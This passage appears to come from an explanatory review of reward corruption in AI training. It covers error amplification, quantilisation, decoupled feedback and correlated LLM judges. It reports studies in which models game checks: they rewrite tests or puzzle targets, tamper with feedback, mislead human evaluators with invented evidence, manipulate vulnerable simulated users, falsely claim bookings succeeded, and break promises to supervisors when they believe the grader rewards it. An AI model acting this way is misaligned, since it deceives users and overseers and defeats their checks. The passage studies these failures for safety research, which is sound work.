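This account fits Zhang's results only loosely, because errors specific to one problem mostly shrank in Li and colleagues' experiment but stayed about the same in Zhang's main experiment. Nobody has yet measured how widely Zhang's models shared their errors.

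### How many errors the model starts with

The starting share of accepted errors can also determine whether training improves accuracy. Moya and colleagues trained a policy with exact gradients in a small simulation of eight queries, each with 16 correct responses, 16 accepted errors and 16 rejected responses. At the start, two thirds of the policy's responses were accepted, and errors made up 10%, 30% or 50% of those.

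When the starting share was 10%, reward and accuracy rose together. At 30%, accuracy rose at first, then fell while reward kept rising. At 50%, accuracy fell from the beginning.

In the theory, two effects determine whether errors gain on right responses. The first is the self-reinforcement of errors, which strengthens as they spread. The second depends on whether moving from rejected responses towards right ones also moves the policy towards the errors. In the simulation, the two effects initially add up to

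4q − 1,

where q is the errors' share of accepted responses. This is −0.6 for a share of 10%, +0.2 for 30% and +1 for 50%, so errors start to gain once they exceed a quarter of accepted responses.

That threshold depends on how the researchers placed the rejected responses relative to the others, which is where the −1 comes from. When they moved the rejected responses so that this term became −3, accuracy no longer declined at a starting share of 30%, and when it became +1, the decline began almost immediately. So counting errors in advance isn't enough to predict the outcome.

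Moya and colleagues found the same kind of decline in a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, but the verifier checked only the last pair. Every query included a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint always passed. Over 20 rounds of GRPO, the share of responses that passed rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while accuracy fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs followed this pattern. Discarding the responses that failed would have raised accuracy, so the decline is clear evidence of amplification.

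This experiment doesn't test how the starting share of errors affects the outcome, though. Errors made up more than half of accepted responses before training. A second starting model, where the share was 61%, ended with an accuracy of 0.5%, but it differed from the first in other ways too. The shortcut also worked on every query, the condition under which Li and colleagues expect amplification.

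### A trace of cheating in the training data

A small starting share doesn't always protect a model. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave language models an arithmetic puzzle in two files, one with some numbers and a target, and the other with a program to test the solution. The model had to combine the numbers into a formula that equalled the target, but it could also rewrite either file. It earned the reward if the test passed. The researchers determined the true reward by checking the formula against the original puzzle. They called a response a hack if it passed the test without solving the puzzle.

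The first experiment trained eight models with GRPO and no demonstrations. Two learned to hack, and the other six got better at the puzzle. One of the two, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, changed the target to a number it could reach, and it hacked in about 60% of its final responses. Nobody had demonstrated this trick, so it is the nearest thing in these studies to a new error found through training.

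Developers can unintentionally make such discoveries more likely. In experiments on programming tasks, *SimHack* (2026) found that hacking began earlier when the model wrote more responses per query. If one response in 1,000 is a hack, a group of 8 has a 0.8% chance of containing at least one, and a group of 64 has a 6.2% chance. Hacking also began earlier when training moved from easy problems to hard ones, possibly because this order puts the hard problems together at the end, when few correct responses compete with the hacks.

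Khalifa and colleagues next tried a common training method in which a model first learns from a stronger model's solutions. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these were hacks, since o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a formula. After supervised training on these solutions, the models that had not learned to hack by themselves still rarely hacked. But when GRPO followed, hacking rose sharply within 100 steps in the susceptible models, peaking at between 80% and 90% of responses in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B.

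The demonstrations also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B almost always replaced the test with one that passed everything, whereas the 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to hack on its own always changed the puzzle. When the researchers removed the hacks from the demonstrations, Qwen2.5-7B hardly hacked during GRPO and solved about 78% of the puzzles. This is good evidence that those few hacks had caused the problem. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trained models on the same puzzle with hacks in 10% of the demonstrations, and the models again quickly learned to exploit the reward during reinforcement learning.

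Filtering might explain some of this growth. On a puzzle the model solves in 0.1% of its attempts and hacks in 1%, hacks already make up about 91% of accepted responses. However, some models in the study stopped solving puzzles they had solved before, which filtering can't explain.

Larger models were often more susceptible, but not always. When hacks made up 1.2% of the demonstrations, two models with 3 and 4 billion parameters hacked less than 20% of the time, while the larger Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked at all. The smaller models needed a higher concentration. Llama-3.2-3B eventually hacked about 80% of the time when 5% of a set of 2,000 demonstrations were hacks, even though that set contained only 100 hacks, compared with nearly 190 in the larger set with the 1.2% concentration. It reached a similar rate sooner at concentrations of 10% and 20%.

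Khalifa and colleagues' models changed within 100 steps, whereas Zhang's still showed no growth after 800, so training length can't be the main difference. Khalifa and colleagues' models were mostly larger, and replacing the test works on every puzzle. Either difference could explain the contrast, but no experiment has varied the two separately in language models.

### Why copied labels do not spread

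The same demonstrations led to almost no hacking after supervised training and to a great deal after reinforcement learning. The reason is visible in how each method adjusts a response's score, the number from which the model calculates the response's probability. Let π be the probability of a hack on some query. In supervised training, if a share d of the examples for that query show the hack, the push on its score is proportional to

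d − π.

When hacks make up 1.2% of the demonstrations (d), training pushes the model's hack rate (π) up if it is 0.5% and down if it is 3%. The push disappears when π is also 1.2%. Khalifa and colleagues went through their demonstrations five times, but the share of hacks was the same on every pass.

In reinforcement learning without a penalty, the push on an accepted hack is proportional to

π(1 − V),

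where V is again the share of responses that pass. At a π of 1.2% and a V of 30%, this is 0.0084. If the hack grows to 10% and the pass rate to 40%, the push is 0.06, about seven times as strong. A more common hack appears in more of the responses that the verifier scores, so it receives more reinforcement. Updates on other queries can add to this push or oppose it, but nothing in the formula holds the hack at its original share. The push fades only when nearly every response passes, whether or not those responses are right.

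## Can an agent be kept away from wrong rewards?

If audits miss some loopholes and training can amplify them, designers need agents that do reasonably well even when some rewards are wrong. Everitt and colleagues proved that two changes can produce such agents under certain conditions. One makes the agent optimise less hard, and the other lets it check a state's reward from other states.

### Settling for a good state

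A reward maximiser settles in the state with the highest observed reward, even if that is the only state where the reward is wrong. Jessica Taylor proposed an alternative called quantilisation in 2016. In the version that Everitt and colleagues analyse, the agent explores until it has visited every state. It then picks a state at random from those whose observed reward is at least some threshold δ, and stays there.

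The agent's regret is bounded if at most q of n states are corrupt and good states are common. As in the high-regret theorem, "common" means that at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ.

1. At least (1 − δ)n states have a true reward of δ or more.
2. In the worst case, all q corrupt states are worthless but have observed rewards above the threshold. The chance of picking one of them is then at most q/((1 − δ)n).
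3. The agent's expected true reward per step is therefore at least δ · [1 − q/((1 − δ)n)].
4. This is largest when δ = 1 − √(q/n), where it equals (1 − √(q/n))².
5. No policy can earn more than 1 per step, so the long-run average regret is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/n))².

If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the best threshold is about 0.97 and the regret is at most about 0.06. If 4% are corrupt, the best threshold is 0.8 and the regret is at most 0.36. With two corrupt states among 1,000, a quantilising agent loses at most 0.09 per step, whereas a reward maximiser can lose 0.999.

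The quantiliser's loss therefore shrinks as errors become rarer, but more slowly than a classifier's. When errors are rare, the limit on this loss is about 2√(q/n). Half of this comes from accepting states slightly worse than the best, and half from the risk of picking a corrupt one. Making corrupt states a hundred times rarer cuts the limit only tenfold, whereas it would cut a classifier's loss a hundredfold.

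Randomising can help even when corrupt states are placed at random, if they are more likely than other states to have high readings. This is an exception to Everitt and colleagues' remark that randomising would achieve nothing if corrupt states were placed at random. In the example of the robot with 1,000 rooms, about five broken sensors are stuck at 1. If the true rewards range evenly from 0 to 1, about 100 working sensors read 0.9 or more. A robot that picks at random from all the readings of at least 0.9 chooses a broken sensor about 5% of the time, compared with more than 99% for a robot that picks the highest reading.

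### What happened on the grid

Everitt and colleagues also tested quantilisers on the 25-tile grid with one corrupt tile. The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs, with the standard deviation for the quantilisers.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378 ± 0.35 | 0.133 ± 0.27 | 0.049 ± 0.18 |
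| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594 ± 0.43 | 0.621 ± 0.42 | 0.504 ± 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.738 ± 0.35 | 0.666 ± 0.39 | 0.765 ± 0.32 |

The quantilisers did far better than the other agents when there were two or four goal tiles. But the standard deviations are large because an agent that picks a goal tile earns about 0.9 per step for the rest of the run, while one that picks the corrupt tile earns nothing. With four goal tiles and a threshold of 0.8, the agent must have picked a goal tile in roughly 85% of the runs.

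With one goal tile, only two tiles pass the threshold of 0.8, and an agent that chose between them with equal probability would earn an average reward of about 0.45. The actual average was 0.049, so the agent must have ended up on the corrupt tile in about 95% of runs. Everitt and colleagues do not explain why.

The theorem's guaranteed reward of 0.64 doesn't apply to any of the three grids, because it requires at least five tiles with a true reward of 0.8 or more. The quantiliser with a threshold of 0.8 earned more than 0.64 with four goal tiles and less with one or two. Quantilisation works by making the agent choose at random among many good options, so it can't help much when there are few.

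### Why the kind of randomness matters

The softmax agent randomises over actions, so it fails in the two-state environment where all actions but one lead to the corrupt state. A quantiliser with a low enough threshold picks one of the two states and goes there, so it ends up in the corrupt state only half the time.

The same problem arises with whole policies. In most environments the agent can't stay in one place, so it has to choose a policy that moves around. The robot may have a hundred high-reward routes that pass through the shower and only one that passes through the kitchen, so a random choice among them would nearly always lead to the shower. Everitt and colleagues' general quantiliser avoids this by assigning each candidate policy a non-overlapping set of states that supply its reward, then picking a policy with probability proportional to the size of its set. A policy that draws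 its reward from many states is safer because a few corrupt states can't account for most of that reward.

The guarantee is much weaker in this setting. If the robot has to spend half its time in corridors that give no reward, no policy can average more than 0.5, and the formula's bound on regret is at least 0.5. The agent must also estimate the value of every fixed policy, which is impractical outside small examples. Everitt and colleagues still speculate that a quantiliser would suit the boat race, since an agent willing to give up the extra 20% from circling would have many winning policies to choose from.

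### Starting from what people do

Treating all states as equally likely makes sense for a set of rooms but wouldn't work for text, because almost every possible string is gibberish. Taylor's original proposal instead starts from a base distribution, such as how likely a person would be to take each action. The agent ranks the actions by expected reward and samples from the top share of that distribution, such as the top 10%.

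No action can then become more than ten times as likely as in the base distribution. This is the cap on B from the discussion of who chooses the data. According to *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, the expected harm from relying on such an agent is at most ten times that from relying on the base distribution. If people's choices cause a certain accident once in a million, the agent's choices cause it at most once in 100,000, even if every action that causes it looks excellent.

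This protection is only as good as the base distribution, and it weakens when an agent makes many choices. An agent that samples from the top 10% at each of five steps could make some sequence of actions 100,000 times as likely as it is in human behaviour. MIRI notes that Taylor found that ordinary quantilisers perform poorly in repeated games.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that quantilization gives the best guarantee if the observed reward can overstate the true reward by any amount but can understate it only by a limited amount. If overstatement is limited and understatement is not, either maximising the reward or imitating people gives a better guarantee. If neither is limited, only imitation has a guarantee. These results assume that, on average, the observed reward does not overstate the quality of the human demonstrations by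 much.

Carey then compared the methods on three simulated tasks with faulty rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and a reward-maximising agent learned to lean and fall over. The quantilisers got more true reward than the reward maximisers in all three tasks. However, a quantiliser clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, and only by copying the top 1% of demonstrations. The quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including a pinball game, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. Too little data may be part of the reason, since the top tenth of the 380 recorded pinball games is only 38 games.

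*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies limited optimisation to best-of-n selection. A reward model may be accurate only on responses that are typical of the language model, so the method subtracts a penalty from each score, small for typical responses and large for unusual ones. Unlike a quantiliser, which gives up some reward everywhere to avoid relying on any single reading, this method lowers only the scores that look doubtful. It should help least with triggers that are already common, such as "reason step by" in OLMo's responses, because they would hardly count as unusual. The penalty can also rule out responses that are unusual because they are very good.

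### Checking a reward from somewhere else

All these methods leave the agent unable to tell which rewards are wrong. Everitt and colleagues' other solution gives the agent more information, which can contradict a reading that is too high. With decoupled feedback, the agent may see the reward of a randomly drawn state other than the one it is in. For instance, the robot might be in the kitchen and ask a person there whether standing in the shower is worth anything.

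A state is an observer of another if the agent can learn the second state's reward while in the first. Corruption now depends on where the agent is when it receives the information. In a corrupt state, anything it sees about any state's reward may be wrong, while in every other state the information is either correct or missing.

Suppose a kitchen and a shower each have a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of the two rooms is corrupt. In both rooms, a robot sees a reward of 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the shower. These values must be right, because if either were wrong, the robot would have seen a wrong value in both rooms, and both would be corrupt. An ordinary agent would see only the kitchen's reward in the kitchen and only the shower's reward in the shower, which would leave three possible pairs of true rewards.

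Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn the true reward of any state that meets either of two conditions:

- The state has at least one observer that the designers know to be safe. What the agent sees there is right by definition.
- The state has more than 2q observers, where at most q states are corrupt. At most q of the observations are then wrong, so more than q are right. The right ones all agree with one another, so they outnumber any wrong value.

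With exactly 2q observers, q wrong observations could agree on one value and q right ones on another, and the agent couldn't tell which to believe. The two-room example has only 2q observers, but they happen to agree. Three observers are always enough if at most one state can be corrupt, and five are enough if at most two can be.

An agent that can get from any state to any other will collect all the observations it needs in a finite expected time. If every state also meets one of the conditions, the Bayesian agent's average regret falls to zero in the long run. The same agent could lose almost everything when each state was the only source of information about itself.

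Ordinary reinforcement learning meets these conditions only when there is no corruption. Each state has only itself as an observer, and one is more than 2q only if q is zero. A thousand visits to the shower give a thousand readings, all from the same observer.

### Learning from what people do and say

An agent can also try to infer the true reward by watching a person who knows it. If the person leaves the shower whenever possible, the shower probably has a low reward. Some researchers argue that this method protects the agent from wrong rewards, because the agent treats the person's actions as evidence and has no reason to corrupt them. But an action mostly gives information about the states the person could reach soon afterwards, so each state may still have too few observers.

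Everitt and colleagues give an example with two states, a kitchen and a shower. When the robot is in the shower, it always sees the person trying to stay there, yet the person ends up in the kitchen half the time. The person may like the shower but manage to stay only half the time. Alternatively, steam may distort the robot's view, and the person is trying to leave but succeeds only half the time. Both explanations predict the same observations, and nothing the robot sees in the kitchen helps to decide between them. If the robot considers faulty vision unlikely, it will conclude that the shower is better and stay there, with the largest possible regret if it is wrong. The example is more contrived than a shower that breaks a reward sensor, so Everitt and colleagues think agents like this robot may be less vulnerable than ordinary ones.

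Two other sources of information meet the conditions more easily. An agent can read or hear stories about almost any situation from almost anywhere, so each state can be observed from many others. A supervisor can also carefully evaluate situations while the agent is in the laboratory, so all of them can be observed from a safe state. Everitt and colleagues suggest that combining several sources would be safest.

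### When the observers share an error

Supervised learning has long used the same idea by asking several annotators to label each example. If annotators are wrong 20% of the time on a question with two answers, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three is wrong about 10% of the time and a majority vote of nine about 2%. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that improves on a simple majority. It estimates how often each annotator makes each kind of mistake, uses those estimates to work out the most likely labels, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much. It doesn't need examples with known answers.

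The method assumes that annotators' mistakes are independent of one another, given the true label. Nine clerks who have never seen a crossed seven will all enter it as a 4, and their agreement makes the wrong label look certain. Decoupled feedback fails in the same way if everyone the robot asks wrongly believes that standing in the shower is useful, because the number of corrupt observers is then no longer small. Everitt and colleagues' limit on corrupt states is plausible for a faulty sensor, whose errors depend on where the robot is, but they acknowledge that mistakes by the people supplying the information may need different assumptions.

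Language models used as judges share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the correct answer was the one most often chosen by 100 people. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with a formula from survey sampling,

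effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. If φ is 0, all k votes count in full, and if φ is 1, the whole panel is worth a single vote. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges carried 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18, effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

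The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. If the judges had been independent, the majority would be expected to be right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if they were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.

Judges from different companies still made similar errors, and the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors each came from two different companies. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors slightly more alike. Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7%, worse than a simple majority vote. Across four datasets, neither this method nor one that weighted judges by their known accuracy closed more than 11% of the gap to independent voting.

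Some of these items are ambiguous, so a judge that disagrees with most people isn't always wrong. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the judges had only 2.67 effective votes. On another task, where the judges chose the better of two responses and the correct choice was fixed, they had 1.99. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people have between 4.0 and 5.8, so people also share errors, though fewer. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may be less alike.

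Shared errors are more dangerous for an agent than for a classifier, because a policy trained on the panel's verdicts could learn to write responses that mislead all nine judges. Gupta and Joshi cite a method that models the judges' shared errors and beats majority voting on most benchmarks, but they found no study that tested such methods during reinforcement learning.

Some evidence comes from training in which a model supplies the votes itself. The developers draw several answers to a question, treat the most common one as correct, and reward the answers that match it. The answers all come from one policy, so they share whatever mistakes it tends to make. The policy can also raise its reward by giving the same answer more often, even if that answer is wrong. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the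 observed reward kept rising. In another, the model's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%.

### Asking about one action while taking another

Decoupled feedback also led to a training method for agents that can interfere with their own feedback. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, replace rewards with a supervisor's approval, which already takes an action's long-term consequences into account, so the agent needs to maximise only immediate approval. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from that answer.

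Suppose an agent can either work, which the supervisor rates at 1, or press a button, which the supervisor rates at 0 but which adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives next. It currently does each half the time. If it gets feedback on the action it takes, working earns 1 and pressing the button earns 10, so it learns to press the button. If it instead asks for feedback on an action drawn separately from the one it takes, the button adds an average of 5 whichever action it asks about. Working then averages 6 and pressing the button 5, a difference of 1, the same as without tampering.

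The general proof follows the same steps. The average update is the supervisor's approval of an action times the direction that makes the action more likely, plus the tampering bonus times the same direction. Because the agent draws the action it takes independently of the action it asks about, the bonus has the same average whichever action it asks about. Making some actions more likely makes others less likely by the same total amount, so the directions average to zero over the policy's actions and the bonus adds nothing to the average update.

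Uesato and colleagues tested this in a three-dimensional simulation where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stores the agent's feedback, and the agent can change that feedback by pushing the blocks. The table gives results for one task.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
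| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The penalty failed because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time, which the detector missed. Most of the improvement came from using approval, and asking about a separate action removed nearly all the remaining excess. But the approval came from a network already trained on the true rewards, so the agents trained on approval had much better guidance than the ones trained on ordinary rewards. The approval results are averages over only two training runs.

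The method also depends on the tampering affecting all answers equally. If the button added 10 only to answers about pressing the button, that action would score 5 and working only 1. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandising and think the assumption of equal effects is too strong for many real settings. Verifiers with exploitable errors pose a similar problem. A judge that approves any response containing "python" will do so whatever action the model takes, so drawing a separate response to judge doesn't help.

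A later method, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), keeps the short-sighted agent but gives it feedback on the actions it actually takes. It trains the agent to maximise its immediate reward plus an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The forecast must not use what happens afterwards. The agent therefore gains nothing from an early step that makes a later evaluation easier to fool, unless the overseer already thinks that step is a good idea.

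In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, so that a trivial program would pass. Its observed reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. A model trained with MONA had a lower observed reward but wrote much better programs. Farquhar and colleagues found that the cheating could return if the overseer's approval depended on outcomes.

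MONA does not correct errors within a single step. Writing "python" to satisfy a verifier takes only one response, so a short-sighted agent has as much reason to do it as any other agent. Short-sighted training can also prevent an agent from discovering good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. For that reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, whose risks they considered limited. They presented it as preparation for much more capable systems.

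### Consulting a correct verifier now and then

In Everitt and colleagues' theorem, one safe observer is enough to reveal a state's true reward. Egashira and colleagues tried something similar in their arithmetic task by replacing the faulty verifier with an exact one on some training steps. When the planted error had caused a plateau, using the exact verifier on every tenth step restored most of the lost accuracy, though the model learned more slowly. When the error had caused a collapse, the same schedule only delayed it, and preventing it required using the exact verifier on every second step.

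The models mostly kept using the trigger even when the method worked, and the faulty verifier's false positive rate still rose to 1. This was fairly harmless, because once every response contains the trigger, the faulty verifier accepts all of them and the model learns nothing from those steps. The model then learns only from the exact verifier, which rewards right answers with or without the trigger.

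A collapse is harder to prevent because the faulty steps, before they stop having an effect, reinforce a habit that produces wrong answers. One exact step in ten may be too few to counteract this. The exact verifier also becomes less useful as accuracy falls. If 0.6% of answers are right, only about 2% of groups of four contain a right answer, and the exact verifier gives every response in the other groups the same reward of zero. Using the exact verifier on every second step makes the trigger work only half the time on average. In a separate test, the models did not exploit "python" when it worked at that rate.

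The theorem requires only one safe observer because the agent can identify that observer and ignore the rest. In these experiments, training gave equal weight to the updates from both verifiers. A developer who can run an exact verifier on half the steps might therefore get better results by training on those steps alone, although Egashira and colleagues did not report that comparison.

Developers can also use a trusted source more selectively. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that counts a model's majority answer as correct only if a program can verify a formal proof of it. Averaged over nine benchmarks, this did about as well as training with correct answer keys, scoring 35.40 against 35.56 in one comparison. In another study, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented the collapse that self-voting can cause when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they labeled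 a random 20%.

Where no trusted source exists, developers can try to repair the verifier. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers searched for short strings that a language-model judge wrongly accepted and trained the judge to reject them. Over ten training runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the repair prevented all eight collapses seen with the original judges on two datasets. But a fresh search found other strings that the repaired judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time.

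## Do human evaluators and capable models change the picture?

Developers can retrain a language-model judge to close a loophole, but many rewards come from people, whose mistakes are harder to change. Zack M. Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024) discusses how those mistakes affect a model. One of its two characters, Simplicia, cites the experiments in which networks learned to read digits despite having twenty noisy labels for every clean one, and asks why biased human ratings wouldn't also reduce performance only slightly.

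The dialogue ends without an answer. In the discussion that followed, the pessimistic side relied on a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. He holds that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so a model that learns their ratings perfectly also learns their mistakes. This is a direct reply to the digit experiments, which worked because the right label was still the most common one. If most raters fall for the same trick, the most common verdict on responses that use it is wrong, and collecting more ratings does not correct it.

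Optimists can accept this and still expect a small loss. Language models get most of their abilities from predicting text, and training on ratings then adjusts them slightly, often with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. This training reinforces what the model already does rather than searching through every possible way to get a high rating. A model that bribed or threatened its raters would be very different from the starting model.

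The pessimists reply that errors needn't be so unusual. They argue that threats and empty promises are poor ways to get a good rating, but tricking people is often easy, and a model trained on much of the internet has had many examples of what fools people in its training data. They also cite a simulated robot hand trained on people's judgments of videos of it. The hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball, which made it look as if it was grasping the ball.

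Both sides agree that human evaluators' errors are partly systematic. They disagree about whether ordinary training leads a language model to produce outputs that evaluators misjudge, but researchers can measure whether it does.

### Evaluators before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared how often people approved wrong answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using two tasks with known right answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote programs, which counted as correct if they passed a full set of tests (34 on average).

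During training, automated rewards stood in for human judgement. For the questions, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot responses. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

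They then hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether a response came from the model before or after training.

| Task and training reward | Wrong responses approved, before → after | All verdicts that were wrong, before → after | Change in approval, in points |
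|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 |
| Questions, reward model for general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 |

The share of correct responses barely changed, so almost none of the extra approval came from improved accuracy. In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

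The false positive rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so harder questions can't explain the rise. Evaluators put no less effort into judging the trained model's responses. They used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on its programs. Depending on the setup, 71% to 90% of individual evaluators got worse. Training had changed the wrong responses. Wrong answers now came with more consistent arguments and more convincing evidence, some of it invented. Wrong programs were harder to read but passed the few tests that evaluators wrote.

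A control experiment suggests that the faulty rewards caused this. When Wen and colleagues trained models on the true reward, the models gave more correct responses, and their wrong responses misled people far less often.

These results support Yudkowsky's claim that human errors are regular enough for a model to learn. The policy was not trained on these evaluators' judgements, yet what it learned from a substitute for human judgement also misled them. However, it could have done this without learning anything about people, because a program trained to pass two simple tests will probably pass other simple tests too. The models also did not get much worse at the tasks, which for Simplicia is a modest loss, although the evaluators' ratings became much less informative. Evaluators with more time or expertise might have done better.

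### A small minority of users

A model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its response, so it can learn to exploit only mistakes that are common among annotators. When the ratings come from its own users, the conversation contains some information about the rater. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when only some users reward harmful responses.

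The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, the model talked with the users, received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for some conversations, and was trained on those conversations with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single responses marked good or bad. The conversations covered personal problems, risky decisions, travel bookings and politics. When every simulated user rewarded harmful responses, the model learned to give them within a few rounds, although it had almost never done so before in most of these settings. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behaviour.

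In the conversations about personal problems, Williams and colleagues then reduced the share of susceptible users to as little as 2%. The background information described these users as easily convinced or overly dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. The model learned to respond harmfully to the susceptible users and appropriately to nearly everyone else. It still did so when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, as long as something distinguished the two groups.

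If the model couldn't tell users apart, the minority's feedback would have acted like a small amount of random noise. A harmful response would have pleased 2 users in 100 and a good one 98, so training would have favoured the good one. But once the model can recognise the minority, the feedback it gets from them is wrong nearly every time. It then resembles the classifier that learned to misread only crossed sevens, and the damage is limited in the same way. The model doesn't choose its users, so at most 2% of conversations are affected, unless its behaviour brings susceptible users back more often.

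This case still differs from the clerk's mistakes in two ways. Nobody gave the model harmful responses to copy, so it had to produce them itself before feedback could reinforce them. The harm also falls entirely on the people least able to resist it, so an average over all users obscures it. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible.

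The experiment also weakens the argument that a safe starting point keeps a model away from such errors. Mixing in safety data reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. But in the booking task, where a faulty tool made every booking fail, this filter stopped the model from claiming that bookings had succeeded and led it to talk users out of booking instead.

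The main weakness is that the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues accept that most real people would not give such feedback, but their argument depends only on a few people doing so.

Reinforcement could have linked certain cues to certain responses without the model representing what earns a thumbs-up. When Williams and colleagues had the model reason in private before responding, its reasoning usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user and only rarely included an openly harmful motive. But that reasoning may not reflect what produced the response.

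### Acting on beliefs about the grader

To test whether a model knowingly pursues reward, Højmark and colleagues used invented documents to change its beliefs about its grader. They first tried teaching models that one party, such as the grader, preferred a certain coding style. This didn't separate the possible motives, because a model trying to please its users may assume they like whatever the grader likes. So they gave the grader and another party conflicting preferences in the same set of documents.

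For example, one copy of a model reads that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and that the developers prefer single ones. A second copy reads the reverse. The measure is

gap = (rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them) − (rate when the developers do).

The gap is positive for a model that follows the grader, negative for one that follows the developers, and zero for one that ignores both. Each copy trained on roughly 9,200 documents, such as fake news articles, memos and style guides. The documents described what each party rewards but never showed a model acting on it, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

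Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They tested three choices of coding style and compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader rose between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party the grader was compared with. The gap changed much less when the documents set two of the other parties against each other, so the rise wasn't simply due to later checkpoints absorbing documents better. The rise was clear on some tasks but small or uncertain on others.

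They also tested a higher-stakes choice. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then found that it could finish the task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Documents say the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

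At the early checkpoint, the first set of documents made the odds of breaking the promise about twice as high as the second set did. At the late checkpoint, it made them nearly 70 times as high. Another test, in which the model could finish its task only by falsifying a report, gave a similar pattern.

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so documents about a grader that rewards finishing the task changed little. Documents about a grader that rewards honesty nearly eliminated the promise-breaking. This is strong evidence that the model's honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded, but it isn't evidence that the model can use such beliefs to invent new ways of cheating.

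Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the tendency to favour the grader. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks until they learned to rewrite the tests. In one comparison of coding styles, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 15 and 2. The documents never mentioned rewriting tests, so the models had learned something broader than how to rewrite them.

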